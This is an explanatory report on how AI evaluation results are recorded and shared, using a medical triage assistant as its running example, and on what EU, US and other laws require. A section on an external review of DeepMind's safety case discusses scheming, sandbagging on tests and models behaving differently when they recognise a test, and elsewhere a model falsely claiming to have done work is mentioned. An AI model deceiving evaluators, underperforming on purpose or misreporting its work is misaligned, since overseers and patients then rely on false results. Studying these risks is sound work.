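| System prompt | One line asking for careful medical advice | Four pages from the software firm, including "keep replies short" |
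| Tools | None | Can look up the patient's medicines |
| Conversation | One full description, in English | Several short messages, some in Spanish |
| Reasoning effort | Highest setting | A lower setting, for speed |
| Safeguards | Off | On |

Any of these differences could change the advice. The instruction to keep replies short might lead the model to skip a follow-up question, and a safety filter might block a conversation about an overdose. Some differences could improve the advice; for example, the list of medicines might alert the model to a patient's risk of bleeding. The developer's score doesn't measure the combined effect of these differences.

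Evaluators say a test has external validity when its results also hold in real conditions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to match the conditions of use as far as is practical. For a customer-facing product, these include the format of the prompts, the style of interaction and the difficulty of the tasks. But a developer with thousands of customers can't reproduce the conditions of each one, and it needs to keep some test conditions fixed to compare one model with the next.

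Even apparently minor differences seem to matter. In a study of 14 models, the Princeton researchers found that AI agents often coped well with technical failures such as timeouts, yet could fail when someone worded the same request differently. If rewording a request can make an agent fail, four pages of new instructions could too.

The record lets the software firm see the differences and test the ones that matter, though it can't remove them. The firm could start from the developer's settings, as far as customers can reproduce them, and run a sample of the published cases. If it gets roughly the developer's score, it can switch to its own system prompt and run them again, then add the medicine look-up, and so on. A drop from 95% to 80% after the prompt change would suggest that the prompt was the cause. Without the original settings, the firm would have only the 80% score and couldn't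 tell what caused the 15-point difference.

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and the firm can't find this difference by comparing settings. An accurate record can therefore describe an unrepresentative result.

### What a clean result allows

Suppose the developer ran 300 simulated emergencies and the model handled all of them safely. Let *p* be the model's true failure rate in emergencies of this kind. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

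(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

At a failure rate of 1%, the assistant would give unsafe advice to about 1,000 of the next 100,000 emergency patients. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 clean runs can't show that. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence.

| Runs, all without failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in 100,000 uses |
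|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The developer could truthfully write "no failures observed" for every row of this table. Without the number of runs, a reader can't tell whether the upper bound on the failure rate is nearly one in ten or one in ten thousand.

The total number of runs isn't enough either. If the developer wrote 30 cases and ran each one ten times, it also has 300 runs. But if the model gives nearly the same answer every time, the repeats add little information about new patients. In that case, the first row of the table is a better guide than the second.

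Repeats are still useful for finding out whether failures are predictable. The Princeton researchers, who ran each task five times, point out that of two models with the same accuracy, one might always fail on the same tasks while the other fails on different tasks each time. If the triage model always misses strokes in patients who mention only dizziness, the hospital can send dizzy patients straight to a nurse. That kind of fix isn't available if the model misses one stroke in ten at random. The researchers also found that consistency and related properties improved only marginally between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. They call these findings preliminary because they used only a few benchmarks.

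Discarding even one run can change the upper bound. Suppose there was a 301st run, in which the model told a stroke patient to rest, and the developer discarded it because the connection dropped shortly afterwards. Including that run raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%. The developer may have been right to exclude it, but the hospital can judge that only if the record lists the run and the reason for excluding it.

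Scores between 0 and 100% need confidence intervals too. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian government department ISED, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. The results for each question would allow a sharper comparison, since both models answered the same ones. But even in the best case for the second model, where it got the same 83 questions right and four more, the difference could still be due to chance. If the models were equally good, four disagreements would all favour the same model one time in eight.

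Better statistics can narrow some of this uncertainty. In AI 800-3, NIST applied a more elaborate statistical model to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, and found that in many cases it quantified the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. But the resulting intervals cover only random variation in the questions chosen and the answers given. They don't account for wrong marking rules or for the hospital using a different system prompt, so the record should state which errors its intervals cover.

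### What reviewers could not find in DeepMind's safety case

Missing fields cause more trouble when a developer builds an argument on the results. In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that the model cannot cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The argument is that such harm would require both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and enough awareness of the model's own situation, and that tests indicate Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them.

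*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines this argument using Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield helped to invent. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They first read the safety case separately and noted their concerns, so that they wouldn't adopt each other's views. They then checked its scope and logic, worked out for themselves how the model could cause severe harm, weighed the test evidence, and wrote three arguments for the opposite conclusion. Their only contact with DeepMind was to clarify the main claim before they started and to give the company a chance to comment on a draft.

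They could not find several things that a reader would need:

- **The system.** It was unclear whether "the AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails.
- **The setting.** The safety case covers "internal deployment", but doesn't specify which teams would use the model or who would oversee it. Google has about 185,000 employees.
- **The harm.** DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to supply a definition. They chose losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.
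- **The risk target.** DeepMind published no targets for reducing risk and no analysis of how much rigour the dangers called for.
- **The period of validity.** Nothing specified what behaviour would make the argument invalid.
- **Sandbagging.** DeepMind had not ruled out that the model deliberately underperformed on the tests.

The period of validity is especially important here because the argument depends on the model being unable to understand its own situation, and developers are trying to change that. DeepMind has commercial reasons to do so, since a model with this ability is a more useful product.

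The reviewers also faced the transfer problem. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in real deployment. They reached the same verdicts on situational awareness.

They also doubted the first part of the argument. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and it had got through without any stealth. The crash was an accident, but it shows that ordinary controls can let a very harmful change pass.

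It would be unfair to blame DeepMind for all of these gaps. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or had published it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a release. Some of the missing analysis may exist inside the company. The reviewers also praised DeepMind's openness about its argument and considered the gaps typical of the field. Still, an outside reader can't apply a conclusion about "the model" without knowing what the model includes.

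STREAM does not cover all of these omissions. It has one criterion for falsification conditions (the results that would have led the developer to a different conclusion) and another for predictions about near-term performance, but no separate criterion for an expiry date or for changes that should reopen the question. A lapse clause for the triage assistant could take effect after any change to the model or its filters, after a confirmed missed stroke of a kind the test covered, or after six months.

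### How complete current reports are

The best measurement against STREAM is now fairly old. Reed and colleagues, who had all worked on the standard, used it to score three model reports from spring 2025 on 23 criteria. The reports were OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Counting only the best report on each criterion, 16 criteria were at least partly met, including eight that were fully met.

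Individual tests scored much lower than this composite. The best-documented test in the Claude Opus 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of the 19 that applied. In the o3 report, one test met 11 of 20 and another met 8 of 22. A company can evidently document one test well and another poorly in the same report.

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues found no example questions, no full account of elicitation, and no concrete falsification conditions. The hospital would need these to judge whether the test was relevant, whether the testers tried hard enough, and when to stop believing the result.

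These three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so the average report was probably worse. But the companies published them before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was improving. The scores involved some judgement, although the researchers settled disagreements as a group and let the companies comment. The scores don't show how a 2026 report such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card would do.

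*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also graded what companies promise in their safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing severe risks. It scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. On risk governance, which includes transparency, the median was 20%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, so a large part of the gap reflects choices that at least one competitor had made differently.

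Two of their findings bear on what is missing from evaluation records. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and without that definition a reader can't tell what a test result was supposed to show. Some companies had also weakened their commitments between versions of their frameworks without publishing change logs that gave reasons, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a change was a sensible adaptation or a retreat. However, the grades measure only what companies promise, so a company with a vague framework might still keep excellent test records.

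Secrecy is a better reason for the gaps than the effort of writing things down, which probably doesn't explain most of them. McCaslin and colleagues drafted model answers for their criteria and found that a few sentences were often enough. Developers may want to protect hazardous questions, questions that might leak into training data, and commercially valuable elicitation methods. STREAM therefore allows a developer to leave out sensitive details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report.

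ISED similarly suggests three levels of disclosure. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments and oversight organisations get more sensitive material, and the model's developer gets the detailed findings. The hospital isn't an oversight body, so it would presumably get the public version, even though it has to decide whether patients should rely on the model.

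## What records do current AI laws require, and who may see them?

Under current AI laws, most evaluation records go to regulators. A downstream provider such as the triage firm receives a shorter technical description of the model, and the hospital receives what the firm must pass on. The EU has the most detailed rules, some of which already apply. The new US state laws deal with catastrophic risks and mostly require summaries.

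Under Article 2 of the *EU AI Act* (2024), reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws, the Act covers any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, and any deployer located in the EU. A hospital in Chicago that treats only local patients is not covered. But the developer of its model has probably already written the EU documents for European customers, so it is still worth asking for a copy.

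### EU rules for general-purpose models

Article 53 of the AI Act requires a model's developer to prepare one file for regulators and another for downstream providers, the companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The regulators' file covers how the developer trained and tested the model, including its evaluation results. The developer must keep this file up to date and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the regulators' file, and Annex XII lists those of the downstream file.

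| Information | Regulators' file (Annex XI) | Downstream file (Annex XII) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, licence | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| What a customer needs in order to integrate the model | Yes | Yes |
| Data for training, testing and validation | Yes, in detail | Type, origin and curation |
| Training process, computing power and energy use | Yes | No |
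| Evaluation methods and results | Yes, in detail for models with systemic risk | No |
| Adversarial testing | Yes, for models with systemic risk | No |

The last two rows come mainly from section 2 of Annex XI, which applies only to models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, the Act's safety requirements bind every frontier company that has used at least 10^25 computing operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. Most current medical assistants probably run on models above that threshold.

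For these models, section 2 requires a detailed description of the developer's evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for finding the model's limitations. Where applicable, the developer must also describe its adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to make it fail. Article 55 requires the developer to carry out these evaluations with up-to-date methods, document its adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

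The EU AI Act's Annex XII contains nothing equivalent. The closest item it lists is information on the data used for training, testing and validation. The triage firm could therefore learn where the developer's test questions came from without learning how the model performed on them.

The annex is only a minimum. Article 53 also requires the downstream file to give the firm a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and to enable the firm to meet its own legal duties. The triage firm could reasonably argue that it doesn't understand the model's limitations if it doesn't know how often the model missed an emergency in testing. The developer could reply that the model is a general one, that testing it for triage is the firm's job, and that Article 53 protects trade secrets. How far the general standard goes beyond the annex's list is unsettled, so a firm can't count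 on winning that argument.

Developers have good reason to keep some results from customers, such as the transcripts of a bioweapons test. They have much less reason to withhold the results of a medical advice test, or the finding that a model sometimes claims to have done work it hasn't done. Annex XII doesn't require developers to share any of these with customers.

Developers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare either file unless the model has systemic risk, although a downstream firm can run such a model itself. Article 53 also sets no retention period for developers. But Article 54 requires developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the Union, who must keep a copy of the Annex XI documentation for 10 years after the model goes on the market.

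### What the Code of Practice adds

The voluntary Code of Practice turns these short provisions into specific commitments. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Kodama and Chen note that Meta declined to sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission in some other way that they do. Signing isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

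The Transparency chapter covers the two files. Under Measure 1.1, signatories document each model when they release it, update the documentation as the model changes, and keep earlier versions for 10 years after the model goes on the market. They can use a standard form that marks each item as meant for downstream providers, the AI Office or national authorities. Authorities have to request the items meant for them and explain the legal basis and purpose.

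Measure 1.2 is the most useful provision for the triage firm. Signatories publish a contact address, supply the part of the documentation meant for downstream providers, and answer requests for more information if the firm needs it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act. They must answer within a reasonable time, and no later than 14 days after the request except in exceptional circumstances. The commitment is subject to trade secret protection, so a developer could meet the deadline by refusing the request. xAI did not sign the chapter containing this measure, so it has not made the commitment.

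Under Measure 1.3, as reproduced in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), signatories control their documentation for quality and integrity, retain it as evidence of compliance, and protect it from "unintended alterations". Integrity means that a record is complete and nobody has altered it. The phrase "unintended alterations" is weak because it covers an engineer who overwrites a file by accident but not a manager who deliberately removes a bad result. The general reference to integrity should cover the manager too, but the measure only encourages signatories to follow established technical standards and doesn't specify a method.

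#### The model report

The Safety and Security chapter goes much further, but only for models with systemic risk and mainly for the benefit of the AI Office. As Zacherl's copy of the Code shows, the model report has to contain most of what an expert reader would want:

- The developer gives all results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and explains how it ran and scored the tests, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human baselines where these apply (Measure 7.3).
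- It includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any particular transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk (also 7.3).
- It justifies its view that the risks are acceptable, describes how it decided to proceed, and lists foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold (7.2).
- It attaches available reports from external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, or justifies not having used any (7.4).

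The conditions in Measure 7.2 are the kind of lapse clause that reviewers could not find in Google DeepMind's safety case. If one of these conditions is met, the developer has grounds to update the report under Measure 7.6. Other grounds include a material change in the model's abilities or use, a serious incident or near miss, and new evidence that the tests do not reflect real conditions. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. It also updates the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each update includes a changelog with reasons, a version number and a date.

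Five samples are enough to show a reader what a test looks like, but they are a poor way to find faults. Suppose that 5% of the transcripts in a test contain a dangerous answer that the automatic scoring missed. The chance that five random transcripts include at least one of them is:

1 − 0.95^5 = 0.226, or about 23%

| Share of transcripts with the fault | Chance that five samples show it | Samples needed for a 90% chance |
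|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 11 |
| 5% | 23% | 45 |
| 1% | 5% | 230 |

The AI Office can solve the problem by asking for a "sufficiently large number" of further random samples. The developer draws the samples either way, so the calculation also assumes that the developer draws them honestly and from all the runs.

Measure 7.7 gives the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, with only the redactions that national security law requires. However, if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it promptly supplies an interim report. The interim report covers the reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the risk landscape, but not the documentation of the tests. A hospital could therefore be using a model for about three weeks while the AI Office has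 the developer's conclusions but none of the detailed evidence.

Measure 10.1, which implements section 2 of Annex XI, requires signatories to keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including results and strategies, for at least 10 years after the model goes on the market. This description is less than the full evaluation record, and the Code sets no retention period for complete transcripts. A careful developer will keep them anyway so that it can supply more random samples on request. Measure 9.4 sets a separate five-year minimum for records of serious incidents.

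The triage firm and the hospital have no right to the model report. The public gets a summarised version "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the developer may remove material that is commercially sensitive or whose publication would weaken its safeguards.

### EU rules for high-risk systems

The next set of duties falls on the triage firm. The AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so the firm would be the provider of a high-risk AI system and the hospital its deployer.

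None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cooley reports that it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The leasing industry association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Either date could apply to the triage assistant, because EU law may also treat it as a medical device. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains in its recitals that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. An independent guide with the same title, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, notes that the amendments did not roll back anything already in force, so the developer's duties under Articles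 53 and 55 continue.

Under the amended Article 11, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the firm must draw up technical documentation showing that the assistant meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. Annex IV's minimum contents include test logs and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring an evaluation record rather than a description of one. But it covers the firm's tests of the assistant, not the developer's tests of the underlying model. Small firms may use a simplified form for the documentation.

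Article 12 requires that the assistant be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that the firm and the hospital can spot dangerous situations, notice substantial modifications and monitor how it works in practice. For the triage desk, a useful log would include the model version and the urgency level the assistant assigned, though the article doesn't specify these.

Article 13 determines what the hospital receives. The firm must supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". They include:

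- the level of accuracy the firm tested for and the hospital can expect, with the metrics;
- known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce accuracy or create risks to health;
- where appropriate, how well the assistant performs for particular groups of people, and relevant information about the test data;
- changes to the assistant that the firm planned in advance;
- measures for human oversight, and how to collect and read the logs.

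This is better information than a hospital usually gets from a model report, because it describes how the assistant performs in its intended use. If accuracy falls when patients write short messages, and the firm knows or could foresee this, the instructions should include it. But the hospital doesn't get the test logs and signed reports behind the results, and the firm may not know about weaknesses that only the developer has seen.

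Under Article 18, the firm must keep its technical documentation available to national authorities for 10 years after the assistant goes on the market. Each EU country must also arrange for the documents to remain available if a provider goes bankrupt. Article 19 requires the firm to keep the usage logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If a patient complains a year after the assistant gave bad advice, the firm could still have its pre-launch test report but no longer have the conversation. A hospital can prevent this by asking for a longer log retention period in its contract.

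Under Article 25, a hospital that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market takes over the provider's duties, including responsibility for the technical file. A company can also take on these duties by substantially modifying such a system, or by changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. These rules matter for hospitals that build their own tools on a rented model.

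Article 25 matters more to the triage firm. It requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. General-purpose models seem to count as components, so from December 2027 or August 2028 the firm will have a second legal basis, in addition to Article 53, for requesting the developer's test results. The two companies still have to negotiate which results are necessary, and the article also protects trade secrets. A small firm will usually have little bargaining power against a large developer, so what it receives may depend more on the developer's standard contract than on the law.

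Under Article 26, the hospital must use the assistant according to the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it is dangerous. The hospital must also keep any logs it controls for at least six months and tell the firm about serious incidents. These duties depend heavily on the quality of the instructions, because nurses can't watch for a weakness that nobody has described to them.

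### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to large developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws cover catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few specified dangers, such as expert help with a biological weapon, an autonomous cyberattack, or a model that escapes human control, so missed strokes at a triage desk would not count, however many patients died.

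#### California's SB 53

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

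Kodama and Chen explain that large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These developers also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

SB 53 allows a developer to redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must then describe and justify the redaction, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The law imposes no general duty to keep test logs.

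#### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act originally had the strongest record-keeping rule of the three. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing. *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, by the law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman, describes that version's retention period as the time the model is in use plus five years.

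New York's RAISE Act no longer includes a duty to record tests in enough detail to replicate them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original article with one that omits the duty. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* attributes the changes to an effort to align New York with California. The codified version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027.

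Under the new text, a large developer must write and publish a framework that describes "in detail" how it handles catastrophic risks. Its transparency report must include summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the involvement of third-party evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. The developer must also send summaries of risks from internal use to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

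As in California, a developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years. This clause applies to redactions, not omissions. A developer that writes "the model failed 12 of 400 tests" and blacks out the numbers has to keep them, but the clause doesn't require it to keep them if its summary never mentions them. The developer decides how much detail a summary contains, though it may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

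The new office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so New York could recover some of the lost detail through regulations. It is less clear that the office could require developers to keep full test records that they neither report nor publish, because that provision of the Act refers to reporting and publishing.

#### Illinois' SB 315

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and many of its main duties begin in 2028. The act closely follows the other two laws. Large developers must publish a framework and a transparency report, and send the state's emergency management agency a summary of internal-use risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must also report critical safety incidents to the agency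 and the attorney general within 72 hours, and keep unredacted information for five years after redacting a published document.

Illinois adds a requirement that large developers provide the summaries of their risk assessments and results in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would make it easier to compare developers' claims or notice that a figure has changed between versions, although software can't recover details that the summary omits. Large developers must also hire an independent auditor each year and keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years. New York's original Act set the same retention period for test records, but Illinois applies it to the audit report, which doesn't guarantee that records of the underlying tests will still exist.

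All three laws could change or face federal opposition. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a national policy of minimal regulation, according to an article on Mondaq.

### Colorado and South Korea

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, is closer to what the triage firm and hospital need because it requires developers to give documents to deployers. The Act defines a developer as anyone who develops or substantially modifies a high-risk AI system, which for the triage assistant would probably be the software firm. As passed in 2024, the Act requires the developer to give deployers a summary of the training data, the system's known limitations, and an explanation of how it evaluated the system's performance and reduced the risk of discrimination before offering it. Deployers must carry out impact assessments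 and keep them for at least three years after they stop using the system.

The Act mainly addresses algorithmic discrimination, so it is better suited to revealing that the assistant underrates emergencies among older patients than that it underrates them in general. It is also less settled than the other laws. In August 2025 lawmakers postponed its start to 30 June 2026, which gave them another session to rewrite it. A company in Colorado should therefore check the text in force before relying on the 2024 duties.

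South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires businesses that provide high-impact AI, which includes some healthcare systems, to manage risks, protect users, arrange human oversight, and keep documents showing what they did to make the system safe and reliable. The government's 2025 draft enforcement decree set the retention period at five years. A separate provision requires operators of very large models to assess and reduce risks over the model's life and submit the results to the science ministry. The retained documents are useful to an investigator, but the duty to keep them doesn't by itself entitle a hospital to a copy.

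### Who sees what

The table compares these rules. The Colorado row gives the duties as enacted in 2024, and the South Korean retention period comes from the 2025 draft decree.

| Law | Duty holder | Evaluation content | Retention | Regulator sees | Downstream provider sees | Deployer sees | Public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developer | Methods and results, in detail for systemic-risk models | 10 years, by a non-EU developer's representative | Annex XI file, on request | Annex XII file, without results | Nothing directly | Summary of training content |
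| EU Code of Practice | Developers that signed | Methods, results, baselines, five or more samples per relevant test | 10 years for descriptions | Full model report | Annex XII file, and answers within 14 days | Nothing directly | Summary, where necessary |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Triage firm; hospital for its own logs | Firm's test logs and signed reports | 10 years for documents; at least 6 months for logs of use | Documents and logs, on request | What its agreement with the developer specifies | Instructions with tested accuracy and known risks | Entry in an EU register, for listed uses |
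| California SB 53 | Large developer | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and results | 5 years for redacted information | Internal-use summaries, incident reports | Public version | Public version | Framework, transparency report |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developer | As in California | 5 years for redacted information | Internal-use summaries, incident reports | Public version | Public version | Framework, transparency report |
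| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027, partly 2028) | Large developer | As in California, machine-readable | 5 years for redacted information; deployment plus 5 years for audit reports | Internal-use summaries, incident reports, redacted audit report | Public version | Public version | Framework, transparency report, redacted audit report |
| Colorado AI Act | Developer and deployer of a high-risk system | How the developer evaluated performance and discrimination | 3 years for impact assessments | Documents, on request | Documentation, if it is a deployer or further developer | Documentation for its impact assessment | Summary on a website |
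| South Korea AI Basic Act | Provider of high-impact AI | Documents on safety measures | 5 years | Documents, on request | No specific right to test records | No specific right to test records | No test records |

Consider how these rules would treat the discarded run from the earlier example, in which the model told a stroke patient to rest.

The AI Office might never come across a test of emergency medical advice. The Code's model report covers systemic risks, mainly weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, so the developer may leave the test out. The AI Office could still request the results under Article 53, but it would first need a reason to ask about medical tests, and the description it received might not mention discarded runs. The test is also outside the definition of catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois.

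The triage firm has a better chance. If its developer has signed the Transparency chapter, the firm can write to the published contact address and ask how many emergency cases the developer ran, on which version, and how many runs it excluded and why. The firm should explain that it needs this information to understand the model's limitations, because that is the condition in Measure 1.2. A developer that wants to keep its test questions secret could still answer, because counts and reasons reveal very little about them.

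The hospital has no such right against the developer. Once the high-risk rules apply, the hospital will get the firm's accuracy figures and any known risks. Those would include the missed stroke only if the firm had learned of it. Until the rules apply, the hospital has to rely on its contract. The contract could require the firm to send the 14-day request before the purchase, pass on the reply, and repeat the request whenever the developer changes the model.

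## How should a documentation duty be designed?

Through its contract, the hospital can get only the information that the triage firm can get from the developer, and a small firm has little bargaining power. A legal duty could give both the hospital and the firm a right to that information. Rule-makers drafting such a duty have to decide whom it covers, what triggers a new record, what the record contains, who keeps it and for how long, who may read it, and who must be told when a conclusion fails. Other fields have tried many of these options.

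### Good Laboratory Practice

In the 1970s, makers of drugs and pesticides sent many of their safety tests to Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, then the largest private laboratory in the United States. Rosner and Markowitz, in *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It*, put the laboratory's output at about 22,000 toxicology studies, or 35% to 40% of all tests in private labs. Regulators relied on reports of these studies much as the hospital relies on a system card.

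Mistakes in the data eventually led an expert from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to visit the laboratory. RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*, a history from an association of research-quality professionals, lists incomplete safety data and fabricated records among the findings. Mice had drowned in their feeding troughs and rotted before anyone examined them. According to Common Dreams' *"Poison Papers" Snapshot* (2017), the laboratory's raw data contained the code "TBD/TDA", which investigators learned stood for "too badly decomposed". A regulator who read only the final reports would probably not have seen the code.

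A wider survey found similar problems at other laboratories, as RQA notes. The FDA issued its Good Laboratory Practice rules in December 1978, and they took effect in June 1979. They require four things that an AI rule could copy:

- The laboratory keeps the raw data, meaning the original worksheets and notes that someone would need to reconstruct the study, in an archive with a named person in charge.
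- Anyone who corrects an entry leaves the original readable, and signs, dates and explains the change.
- A quality assurance unit, separate from the people running the study, inspects the work and checks that the final report matches the raw data.
- The same unit keeps a master schedule of every study at the laboratory.

The master schedule is probably the most valuable of these for AI. An inspector can ask for the file on each study it lists, so a missing file is easy to notice. The laboratory must also keep records of abandoned studies for at least two years. An AI developer could keep a similar list of every evaluation it starts, maintained by someone outside the team that wants to release the model.

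ENSSER, a European network of scientists critical of industry-run testing, objects that Good Laboratory Practice does not guarantee a study's scientific quality, and that governments adopted it instead of setting up an independent system. The first objection is correct, because a developer could keep perfect records of a triage test that includes no stroke cases.

### SOC 2

A SOC 2 report lets thousands of customers rely on one audit of a supplier, such as a cloud host. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria, which always cover security and can also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. An independent accounting firm examines the supplier's controls and gives an opinion on them. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period of months. Customers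 usually sign a confidentiality agreement and can then read the auditor's tests and any failures found.

The report also lists "complementary user entity controls", the things the customer must do for the supplier's controls to work. For example, a cloud host can protect its servers, but only the hospital using them knows when a nurse has left and her account should be closed. The auditor's opinion is based on the assumption that the customer does these things.

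An evaluation record could include a similar list of the conditions on which each conclusion depends. The developer's conclusion that the model gives safe emergency advice might hold only if the firm keeps a filter switched on. The firm's conclusion might hold only if a nurse reviews every patient the assistant rates as non-urgent. The hospital could then check those conditions before relying on either conclusion. A supplier could abuse the list by filling it with conditions that no hospital can meet, so the rule should require each condition to be practical and to correspond to something in the tests.

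A SOC 2 report can also omit part of the supply chain. Under the "carve-out" method, the auditor doesn't examine the supplier's own suppliers, so the triage firm could give the hospital a clean report that excludes the company whose model writes the advice. Even a report that included that company would mostly cover data protection and wouldn't establish whether the advice was good.

### HTI-1

The closest precedent for the hospital is an American rule that lasted about two years. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. ONC's HTI-1 rule required the makers of this software to supply "source attributes" for each decision-support tool they provide, including who developed and funded it, its intended and out-of-scope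 uses, and descriptions of its training and test data. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) gives the deadline as 31 December 2024.

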